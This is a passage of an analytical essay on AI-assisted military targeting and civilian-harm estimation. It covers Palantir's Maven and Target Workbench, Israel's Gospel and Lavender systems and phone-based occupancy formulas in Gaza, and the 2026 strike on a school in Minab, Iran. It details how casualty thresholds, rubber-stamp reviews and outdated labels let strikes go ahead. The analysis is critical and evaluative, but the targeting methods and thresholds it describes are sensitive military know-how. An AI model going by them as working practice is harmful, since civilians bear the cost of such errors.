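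The software flags places where civilians may be present, even if they are only passing through. A user confirms or rejects each suggestion, and later Collateral Concern Checks can include the confirmed places. In a hypothetical case, an aid worker posts a photograph of families in a closed school 60 metres from a target. The software links the photograph to the school, an analyst confirms the link, and the next search within 100 metres of the target finds the school.

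If the analyst rejects the suggestion because the photograph has no date, the next search may return nothing. A commander who sees only that result won't know there was any doubt. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a product brochure, describes a log of changes to each target, which might record the rejection. Showing the approving officer every rejected suggestion, with the analyst's reason, would be safer still.

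A warning can be lost when a reviewer mistakenly rejects a suggestion, but also when the software fails to find the photograph. Requiring a person to review every suggestion doesn't help when the software misses a photograph, because the reviewer has nothing to confirm or reject.

The brochure also describes alerts for ageing intelligence and a feature that lets authorised users require extra approvals for sensitive targets. Both could be useful even if the AI finds no civilians. For example, a notice that the latest image is three weeks old gives staff a reason to look again.

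Esteban Burgos-Herrera, another Palantir engineer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the software informs trained officers and that a human should make the targeting decision. The software could still be used to clear a target for a strike. The magazine suggests that such tools could reduce delays by giving commanders more assurance about collateral damage. Retired general David Deptula told the magazine that during the campaign against Islamic State in 2015, approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days because some targets required complete certainty of zero collateral damage. If commanders approve a strike sooner because a check found no civilians, they are treating that result as a reason to strike.

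The demonstration showed how the tools work, but the article has no figures on how often they miss civilians or raise false alarms. A force would need those figures before it let a result showing no civilians replace any other check.

### Thousands of targets a day

Deptula embraces these tools for campaigns like the one in Afghanistan, where aircraft attacked a handful of targets a day. He doesn't think they would be useful in a war between the United States and China. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that there might be thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day in such a war, and that the most important commanders would be in deep bunkers, far from civilians.

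The number of targets is a stronger objection to human review than to the search itself, because a database search can easily run 5,000 times a day. Suppose a force considers that many targets daily and the software proposes four possible civilian locations near each. Reviewing all 20,000 locations at two minutes apiece would take about 667 hours, or more than 80 people working eight-hour shifts. A team of 20 working the same shifts would have about 29 seconds for each location, even if it did nothing else.

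The point about bunkers is fair but applies to only some of the targets. Deptula also mentions infrastructure and lines of communication, and many civilians live near railways, ports and bridges or use them every day. A defence official told the magazine that jamming could also send weapons off course and into civilians.

American forces used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS.

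Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian harm, thinks AI could improve militaries' record. She suggests using it to model how weapons would damage essential civilian infrastructure, given the local terrain and building materials. But she worries that the speed AI offers conflicts with the need to study carefully who is in the area.

A military that saves an hour by automating a search can use it to watch the target for longer or to attack more targets. Spink's concern is persuasive because the people who buy targeting software often want the latter. Palantir promises in its brochure to reduce "the total time to decision-making". A rule that reserves some of the saved time for civilian checks would help, but commanders under pressure will be tempted to relax it.

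### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Somalia offers a rare chance to compare civilian harm before and after a military introduced a detector. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the article about Barisha, divides the two periods at December 2017, when Maven reached Baledogle Airbase.

The data come from Airwars, which took over an older record of strikes in 2019. Its staff spent nine months reviewing several hundred declared and alleged US actions, along with local reports of civilian harm. They rate a claim as "fair" if they find two or more credible sources for it, according to The Intercept (2020). Bot Mutiny gives the main results, from which the deaths per strike below follow:

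| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. If each strike had continued to kill 0.39 civilians on average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 come from the higher average number of deaths per strike.

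The higher rate could partly be chance. One in seven of the earlier strikes is about nine strikes, and one in five of the later ones is about 31. With counts this small, the rates could easily differ this much even if the underlying risk had not changed. A single strike with many deaths could also change the average a lot.

In March 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the Obama-era "near certainty" standard for strikes there and let officers lower in the chain of command approve attacks. Contractors also took on a larger role.

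Reported strikes increased sharply after the March directive, according to Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than three times as many as the year before. Maven did not reach Somalia until near the end of that year, so it cannot have started the rise.

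Comparing the two periods doesn't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the software. The new rules covered only about the last nine months of the "before" period but all of the "after" period. Comparing those nine months with the following two years would be fairer, but it would leave very few strikes in the first group.

December 2017 is also a doubtful starting point for Maven's effects, because its first users in Somalia disconnected it. Nobody outside the military knows when they began to rely on it or which strikes it influenced. Shabibi acknowledges that the number of strikes Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria remains classified, and that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions is nearly impossible.

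One strike from the later period shows why that information matters. In April 2018, American drone operators attacked a vehicle in Somalia and then fired at what they took to be a lone survivor running away. It was a woman, Luul Dahir Mohamed, with her four-year-old daughter, Mariam Shilow Muse. The Intercept (2023) reported that the observers had not noticed the child, whose presence should have stopped the attack. Maven may have missed her too, or someone may have ignored what it found, but it may not have been running at all, in which case we can't learn anything about the detector from the deaths.

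Counting the dead is also difficult. The Intercept (2019) reported that the military may have counted some civilians as combatants, which would lower the official count. Airwars relies partly on local reports and can include deaths that officials reject. Journalists and investigators may also have found a larger share of the deaths in later years if they paid more attention to Somalia then.

Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, and the Somalia figures support that limited conclusion. They don't show that Maven caused any of the additional deaths or failed to prevent others. A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept and Airwars that the technology was "critical" to protecting civilians, but the figures don't support that claim either.

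A detector could make each strike safer for civilians and still increase the number of civilians killed. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, or 40 in total. If better detection halves the deaths per strike but finds enough new targets for 300 strikes, the total rises to 60. Maven's purposes included finding more targets and speeding up attacks, so any fair test has to measure total civilian deaths as well as deaths per strike.

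Strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024 ought to have been easier to study, because a senior Central Command official said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets. Airwars describes this as the first such statement about individual US strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) identifies a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, as the first civilian killed in strikes that officials had acknowledged were AI-assisted. Central Command later said it "did not know" about the use of AI in the strikes. Unless crews record what the software marked before each strike and how they responded, investigators will struggle to tell whether the software missed a civilian or a person ignored its warning.

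## Casualty estimates and thresholds in Israel's Gaza campaign

Journalists have learned far more about the estimates behind Israel's bombing of Gaza than about Maven's part in American strikes, because many people who worked with the Israeli systems spoke to them. The war began after Hamas-led gunmen attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people. By 10 November, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in an 11-day campaign in 2021.

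Those totals appear in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, which interviewed seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. The New York Times later interviewed more than 100 soldiers and other sources and reviewed dozens of military documents, according to Ynetnews. The Washington Post, whose investigation the NZ Herald republished, interviewed more than a dozen people. Many of the sources are anonymous because it is a crime in Israel to describe military technology without government approval. The IDF rejects much of what these sources say.

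The Gospel proposes buildings to attack, Lavender scores people, and a separate calculation estimates how many civilians are in a building. Public argument about "AI targeting" in Gaza often conflates the three.

### The Gospel

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) combines the results of hundreds of prediction algorithms, according to the Post. It searches intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One image model learned to recognise a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. An analyst vets each suggestion, and if it passes, a senior officer adds it to a list called the target bank.

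Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 a day in 2021. In the 2023 war, the military ran out of existing targets within days and used the Gospel to produce more.

+972 Magazine's sources said the Gospel recommended attacks on houses where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad lived, including junior ones. Most of these houses had no military use. When a force runs out of targets such as rocket launchers and starts striking its enemies' homes, the civilian estimate matters far more, because families live in most of those homes.

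The IDF describes the Gospel more modestly in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a statement it published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026. According to the IDF, the system suggests objects that deserve an analyst's attention. The analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike.

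### Lavender

Lavender estimates how likely a person in Gaza is to belong to an armed group. Abraham (2024) revealed the system in *‘Lavender’*, another investigation for +972 and Local Call. Its main claims, as summarised by Fortune (2024), were that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100, marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants and was about 90% accurate. Fortune could not verify the sources.

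Human Rights Watch (2024) found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers give the software a list of suspected militants and a much larger set of people whose status they don't know. The software learns what the suspects have in common and looks for others who resemble them. The larger set contains both civilians and undiscovered fighters, so developers have no confirmed civilians in it on whom to measure how often the software wrongly flags a civilian.

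People familiar with Lavender told the Post that a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed their phone number or address. The last two signs are much less useful in wartime, because families who flee their homes also change addresses and may lose their phones.

If 90% is the share of marked people who belonged to an armed group, about 3,700 of the 37,000 did not. Officers reportedly chose the score above which someone became a target. A lower cut-off would add people whose scores made them less likely to be members, so the share would probably fall below 90%.

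The IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" for connecting existing intelligence about militants. It says the database is not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and that analysts can't rely on someone's inclusion alone. A database can store a score beside each name, so this description may be compatible with the witnesses' account. The IDF and the witnesses disagree more about how much checking followed.

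Lavender's mistakes distort estimates of civilian harm, although the system doesn't produce those estimates itself. If it wrongly marks a man as a fighter and nobody corrects the error, planners leave him out of the civilian count and treat his death as a military gain.

### Counting the people in a building

The military had divided Gaza into 620 areas, each the size of several city blocks, according to Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*. Software estimated how many phones were active in each area and compared this with activity before the war. Officers then assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its surroundings:

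**people assumed in the building = pre-war residents × share of the area's residents who remain**

Researchers have made similar phone-based population estimates for American neighbourhoods, but Israeli officers applied theirs to single houses. Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* gives Gaza's population as 2.3 million, so an average area had about 3,700 residents.

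A soldier told the Post how his unit used such a program for a planned bombing of about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program showed a green light if it put a building's occupancy at 25% or less, which was enough to send the case to a commander. He said it did not account for children without phones, or for phones that were turned off or out of battery.

Two intelligence sources described much the same calculation in +972 Magazine's June 2025 investigation, *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty*. In this account, an area was marked green when no more than 20% of its population remained. A house in a green area that had ten residents before the war would appear in the system with two.

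In a hypothetical area of 40 houses with ten residents each, 320 of the 400 people leave and 80 stay, so the formula gives two people per house. The 80 who stayed have gathered in the four houses with the safest ground floors, 20 in each, and the other 36 houses are empty. The forecast is correct for the area as a whole but too low by a factor of ten for each occupied house.

The timing of strikes can make this worse. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military has a tool, reportedly called "Where's Daddy?", that tracks phones to alert operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often a family home. An officer who waits for such an alert will rarely hit an empty house. In the example, the formula gives the average across all 40 houses, which is two people, but a planner needs the average across occupied houses, which is 20.

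The pre-war figures may have been wrong as well. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data for all 620 areas in the source code of the military's evacuation website, apparently left there by mistake. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch couldn't confirm what the military used the data for. If officers used it for strikes, their starting population figures left out every child born since the census, a group that Just Security says makes up more than a quarter of the people in Gaza.

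Comparing phone use with pre-war levels corrects for people who already had no phone before the war. The correction fails if those who stay are less likely to carry a phone than those who leave. Muhammad Shehada, a political analyst from Gaza, told +972 Magazine that old and disabled people, pregnant women and orphans would remain even in areas that Israel had occupied for some time.

Two people told the Post that the software also used image recognition on drone footage to count civilians. But according to Ynetnews, the Times found that the military often relied on phone activity across broad areas instead of tracking particular buildings, as it had in earlier campaigns.

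Intelligence sources said the army didn't check afterwards how many civilians it had killed, so there is little evidence of how far off its forecasts were. +972 Magazine learned of one school where the army killed three times as many civilians as the number of people it had estimated were there. That same spring, a strike on a doctor's home in Khan Younis, for which no forecast has been published, killed nine of her ten children and fatally wounded her husband. The army responded that it had targeted "suspects" and that Khan Younis had been evacuated.

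These 2025 claims rest on two intelligence sources. Yuval Abraham, who reported them, says in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that he generally wants at least three sources when he has only testimony. But the calculation closely matches earlier reports in the Post and the Times, so that part of the story is hard to dismiss. The IDF had not replied to +972 when the article appeared.

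The IDF says in its general statement that it assesses expected harm using "all reasonably available information". Just Security suggests the IDF might defend the statistical method by arguing that better intelligence may have been impossible to get in the first days of the war, and that an area average was better than nothing. This defense is plausible for an urgent strike in October 2023 but much weaker for one in May 2025, after drones had watched a territory about 25 miles long for 19 months.

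The soldier who described the traffic light said that without AI, the military might have called people to ask whether they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate. The IDF told +972 in 2023 that it had made more than 25,000 live calls to warn people at or near targets, so it could phone people on a large scale. A call would also warn the person the military wanted to kill, which may be why officers preferred a method that nobody in the house would notice.

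### Casualty thresholds

The New York Times obtained details of how the limits on civilian casualties changed. Ynetnews gives these figures from its investigation:

| When | Reported limit on civilians at risk |
|---|---|
| Earlier operations | Usually 0 per strike, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
| From 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 per strike, even for low-ranking fighters |
| From 10:50 p.m. on 8 October | A total of up to 500 a day |
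| Two days later | No daily limit |
| From November 2023 | Half the earlier limit per strike for low-priority targets |

Mid-ranking officers could approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each. To target some Hamas leaders, senior officers approved strikes that they knew could each endanger more than 100 civilians.

Other accounts give similar numbers. Fortune reports Abraham's figure of 15 to 20 civilians for a junior militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, told the Post it was about 15. The agreement makes a limit in this range credible, although some soldiers may have talked to more than one of these sources.

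The IDF confirmed to the Times that its rules for approving strikes had changed after 7 October, and said its forces had consistently followed the law. A senior officer said the military had believed Israel's existence was in danger, because gunmen were still inside the country and Hezbollah might invade from Lebanon. According to the officer, commanders wanted thousands of strikes in a short time, so they let lower-ranking officers approve them.

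IDF sources told the Times that the daily limit was a precaution to hold down the number of strikes, but Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, thought mid-level officers might have read it as a quota. Either way, the limit could do little to protect people in a particular house, because whether a strike was within it depended on how many others the force had carried out that day.

The Times compared two attacks on Shaldan al-Najjar of Islamic Jihad. In 2014, the military phoned his neighbours and fired a small warning strike at his roof before bombing the house. The warnings allowed everyone to escape, including him. On 10 October 2023, the military gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby.

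### Time spent on each target

One of Abraham's sources said that early in the war he usually spent about "20 seconds" on each person Lavender had marked before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. He also compared the reviewers to a "rubber stamp", according to an extract in Longreads (2024).

The Post found a wider range of vetting times for recommendations from the Gospel or Lavender, from three minutes to five hours. Analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but two people said that the military cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another person accepted halving the work in wartime, but said that "they sometimes cut all the work".

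The number of targets helps to explain why the reviews were short. About 300 soldiers worked in the target centre early in the war. If all of them had spent eight hours a day reviewing Lavender's 37,000 names, they would have finished in under an hour at 20 seconds per name, or in about 11 weeks at five hours per name. The longer review would have been too slow for commanders who wanted the whole list available within days.

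The IDF says its procedures require a trained analyst to identify every target and forbid any technology from doing this instead. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), which tries to reconcile the IDF's account with that of witnesses, reports that the IDF also denied "outright" that its tools were part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because the IDF describes what its rules require, while the witnesses mostly describe what people did under pressure. Even a check that lasts 20 seconds is done by a human. The accounts do conflict where witnesses say that commanders relaxed the rules.

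Former officials told the Post that intelligence reports didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," one said. A senior commander who wanted to be more careful with machine-made recommendations could not have identified them.

### How a threshold turns an estimate into a decision

Five of +972 Magazine's sources said that each target file for a private home listed, under the heading "collateral damage", the number of civilians likely to die. One of them said that when the general directive became "Collateral Damage 5", "we can act on all target files that are five or less."

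A security official who had worked on earlier campaigns recalled that a house marked "Collateral Damage 5" was approved in those campaigns only if a senior Hamas commander was known to live there. Someone had to weigh the five civilians against the importance of the target. Under the blanket directive, whoever set the limit had already made that comparison for every house, and an officer only had to check whether the estimate was below the limit.

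Lowering the occupancy rate for an area can bring many buildings under the casualty limit at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that the limit is 20 and a block of flats had 100 residents before the war. At an occupancy rate of 100%, the forecast is 100, far over the limit. If the area's rate falls to 20%, the forecast drops to 20 and officers may strike the block. They may also strike every other building in the area that had 100 or fewer residents before the war, although nobody has checked any of them. If 60 people are still in the block, the forecast is a third of the true figure.

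Officers who rely on a green label are therefore using the estimate to clear a strike. The label also leads them to check the wrong cases. They have a reason to re-examine a forecast above the limit, because a lower number would let them attack, but little reason to question one already below it. Even if a model's errors were evenly balanced between overestimates and underestimates, those left uncorrected when a strike went ahead would tend to be underestimates.

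The Israeli limits reportedly determined who could approve a strike, as the former American threshold did. When most casualty forecasts fall below the limit, the strikes that mid-ranking officers can approve themselves affect far more people than the strikes they must refer to their superiors.

The IDF denies that it worked this way. It says its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm and military advantage of each strike, and don't permit strikes "on a category basis". A separate casualty estimate in every file would meet part of that requirement, but it would not show that anyone had considered whether killing that particular fighter justified the expected deaths. The most useful evidence would be how often commanders refused strikes that were under the limit. If they refused a fifth, for example, that would mean they treated the limit as a maximum and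 still judged each strike, whereas refusing almost none would mean they approved strikes simply for being under it. Neither the IDF nor the journalists have published such a figure.

The military value of the targets may have fallen too. +972 Magazine's two sources said most of the people the army targeted after March 2025 were low-level and some had no rank. If the limit on civilian deaths stays the same while the targets matter less, each strike becomes harder to justify, but comparing expected civilian deaths with the limit gives the same result.

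Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The estimates fall well short of proving his charge about the leaders' intentions. His claim about appearances is easier to support, because an automated system can produce a file, a forecast and a signature line for every decision, however little thought went into it.

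### Poor estimates or permissive limits

Disclosures since mid-2025 have mostly concerned how many deaths commanders were willing to accept. In August 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported on a classified Israeli database that listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or "probably dead" as of that May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 dead by then, so 17% of the dead were fighters and 83% were civilians, according to Middle East Eye. The military did not dispute that the database existed. The civilian share would be lower if the military had killed many fighters it never identified by name.

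The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* points out that a ratio for the whole war can't show whether any particular attack was proportionate. It also can't show that the occupancy estimates were wrong. The database implies about five civilian deaths for each fighter, which is well within a limit of 20, so even perfect forecasts could have produced that ratio.

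In September 2026, the documentary *NAZA*, named after a Hebrew military abbreviation for collateral damage, presented anonymous testimony from people it described as Unit 8200 soldiers. One interviewee said the IDF had approved a strike that risked 500 civilian deaths. The IDF called this "completely false" and said there was no evidence for it and that nobody could independently verify the interviewee's service or role (Ynetnews' *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026)).

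Truthout reported that an Israeli strike on the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari in Jabalia on 31 October 2023 killed at least 126 people, and that +972 and Local Call had found that commanders authorised up to 300 civilian deaths. The Jerusalem Post's *The mystery of the Ibrahim Biari '300 NAZA' case* treats the figure of 300 as unresolved, but gives a similar death toll from Airwars and says the vast majority were civilians. An Israeli veteran quoted in Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* (2026) said that nobody could authorise 300 possible civilian deaths and still claim to have done everything to avoid them.

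If the witnesses are right about Jabalia, commanders there expected a massacre and accepted it, so a better model of who was in the buildings would not have changed their decision unless it raised the forecast above 300. In Khan Younis, by contrast, officers recorded families as absent from their houses, and accurate counts might have put some of the strikes over the limit. +972's sources attributed most of the deaths to permissive limits, but nobody outside the military can check that without the forecasts in the target files.

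## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. American target data apparently still listed the building as part of the naval base next door. Unlike officers in Gaza, who reportedly relied on poor estimates of how many people were in a building, the planners of this strike seem to have misidentified the building itself, so they had no reason to estimate how many children were inside.

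### What the public evidence shows

The attack came between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., during lessons, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike. Between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved the children into an inner prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them. Another missile then hit the prayer room. Just Security counts three missiles, while a United Nations fact-finding mission counted two.

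The UN mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 had died, but did not present that as a final count. Just Security gives a figure of at least 165, and Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) gives 175. The sources agree that most of the dead were children.

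The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base that day, and weapons experts found that fragments matched the same type of missile. No other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

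Satellite images show that the school building was once part of the base run by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. Just Security adds that the watchtowers were removed, a sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school had also had an online presence for years. Amnesty International studied more than 30 satellite images and concluded that precision-guided weapons had hit the school, possibly because of outdated intelligence (JURIST's *Rights group demands accountability for US strike on Iran school* (2026)).

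The Post noted that the school might still have had ties to the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Such ties would not have made it a lawful target, because a school that teaches officers' children is still a civilian site unless someone uses it for military action.

### What Bloomberg's sources described

In September 2026, Bloomberg published an investigation that drew on accounts from officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The Pentagon has not released the review, so this account of how the mistake happened depends mostly on unnamed people. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives a detailed summary, but it appeared in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. Its headline overstates AI's role, since Bloomberg's sources described AI as one of several causes. EconoTimes reports many of the same findings more soberly.

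The mistake began with outdated US databases, which had listed the compound as a military site for years, although a 2018 satellite image already showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, and the people who later planned the strike never received the correction.

The Defense Intelligence Agency runs both the main database, MIDB, and its delayed replacement, MARS. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson referred only to the thorough work of the agency's analysts, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly took the agency's label and produced coordinates without checking the label against current images.

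Nobody seems to have compared new satellite images with old ones. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison, and reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the whole area was military.

The order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, to draw up target lists in minutes, work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site.

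Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, which it did not do. If that is right, they treated the absence of a flag as a reason to go ahead, and so used Maven to clear the strike, although nobody appears to have decided that it should have that role.

By contrast, three of CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did have built-in alerts about old intelligence, and that senior officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck it (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). They said this decision contributed directly to the strike.

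Both accounts could be true. The alerts may have been about the age of the data in many files, while Maven displayed no warning specific to this building, or the sources may have been describing different programs. The remedy depends on whether there was a warning. Better software might help if there was none, but if officers could dismiss a warning to save time, they could also dismiss one from a better system.

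### Whether Maven proposed the school

According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven took in the site with its military label and included it among the targets it recommended for the first day. In earlier accounts, officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed people rather than the software.

These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. If Maven copied a wrong label into a list of recommendations, people had still made the original mistake and failed to correct it. But a recommendation can make an old label look recently checked. Just Security warns that software may have given the error "a false aura of analytical confidence". Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether an AI mistook a school for a base is too narrow.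 It says such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers make judgements.

Planners can make the same mistake without machine learning. In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map. A human team working from the same database might also have chosen the Minab site. With hours instead of minutes, the team would have had more chances to notice the playground, but nobody can say whether it would have done so.

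No official account says a machine made the final decision. Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select or remove targets on its own and that commanders decide. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October 2026 that he believed a person had made the decision. The Pentagon has not published who approved the strike, what they saw or how long they spent on it. Just Security points out that a military lawyer reviewing the target with the same data would not have found the error.

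Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This defence is reasonable for a program that searches and displays other people's data, but weaker for one that recommends targets, because users may assume that a recommendation has passed some test.

The role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is less clear. The New York Times reported that Claude did not create targets directly but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. That report does not show that anyone used Claude in the Minab strike. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without any operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced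 Anthropic’s AI*). A different language model working from the same records would still have identified the site as a naval facility.

### Where a check could have caught the error

The base was a fixed site that American intelligence had known about for years. Planners didn't have to identify a moving car within minutes, as in Kabul, or protect troops under fire, as in Mosul. They had at least four chances to find the mistake.

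The first was the building's recorded function. Each label should include the date someone last confirmed it, and planners could refuse to use any label not confirmed within a set period until an analyst rechecks it, which requires no learned model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 planned targets have labels nobody has confirmed for five years. Checking them at half an hour each would take 100 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 13 people, a small effort for a force preparing to hit 1,000 targets in a day.

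The no-strike list was another chance to catch the error. According to ProPublica, the Post reported that the school was on a US target list and might have been mistaken for a military site. It is not public whether the school was also on the no-strike list. A simple comparison of the two lists would have exposed the contradiction if the school was on both, but if it was missing from the no-strike list, searching that list for sites around the base would not have found it. The analyst's 2019 note was a reason to add the school, but it went into the wrong system.

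A search of public information could have made up for that. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. If a conflicting map entry can only prompt a closer look, a false one takes some time to check but doesn't by itself prevent a strike. An entry could be false because public maps contain mistakes, or because an enemy invented a school to protect a barracks.

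Checking recent imagery would probably have been easiest. The 2015 edition of the American estimation method normally called for images no more than 90 days old, and almost any clear image from the previous eight years would have shown the playground. An image model could have searched the whole target list for such features, but an analyst could have seen them at a glance.

CNA's proposed change detector could have worked only by comparing a recent image with one taken when the military label was correct. Two images from early 2026 would have shown no change, because the school was already there.

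Finally, pattern-of-life surveillance would have shown children arriving in the morning and leaving after lessons. Just Security describes the area as a "non-denied environment", which seems too optimistic if it means that a drone could have watched an Iranian naval base for a week before the war. Satellites could still have photographed the site on several mornings. That would have taken more work than checking a map, and nobody would have ordered it without some reason to doubt the label.

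### Why a correct blast calculation would not have helped

The missiles seem to have hit the building that planners had targeted. The American casualty formula leaves out the occupants of a building that staff have classed as purely military. Even a perfect blast model could therefore have predicted that every classroom would collapse and still forecast no civilian deaths inside. Just Security makes the same point about proportionality. An officer who believed that the building was an empty military facility could have judged the civilian risk to be minimal, and the strike would have passed the proportionality test on paper.

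Greater precision made the outcome worse, if anything. A missile that missed by a hundred metres might have landed on the base.

Blast forecasts would have become useful once someone corrected the label. The school would then have been listed as a protected building beside a real target, and planners attacking the base could have worked out which aimpoints and weapons would spare it, or waited until the children had gone home.

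### The UN finding and the American position

According to EconoTimes, the UN mission saw reasonable grounds to treat the strike as a war crime because it was directed at a civilian object. Just Security agrees that the strike appears to have broken the law but doubts that it was a war crime, at least on the evidence available when it published.

Just Security's analysis considers distinction and precautions separately. Distinction requires the target to be a military objective "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so the building's use in 2012 is irrelevant. The United States holds that an attack is lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target to be military, so the dispute becomes whether that belief was reasonable. On precautions, Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the duty to verify targets with the use of years-old data about a fixed site when unclassified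 images showed a school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a statement issued after the first reports of the US inquiry, also concluded that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

A war crime normally requires more than carelessness. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, covers "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects", and Just Security argues that a database error does not come close to meeting that standard if nobody in the chain knew about the school. The UN mission may have seen more evidence, or may have applied a broader standard that includes recklessness, which some lawyers accept. If CNN's sources are right that officials ignored repeated warnings, recklessness becomes easier to argue, but a general warning about old data does not mean they knew the building was a school.

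Just Security thinks a charge under American military law is more realistic. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it an offence for service members to neglect a duty they knew or should have known about. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But they would have to trace the failure to a particular person, which could be difficult because one office kept the label, another used it and a third approved the strike.

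The later missiles raise a separate legal question. If officers knew the result of the first hit before they released the next missile, they had a chance to stop, but if they had programmed all the missiles in advance, nobody looked again between hits. Just Security says investigators must establish which happened.

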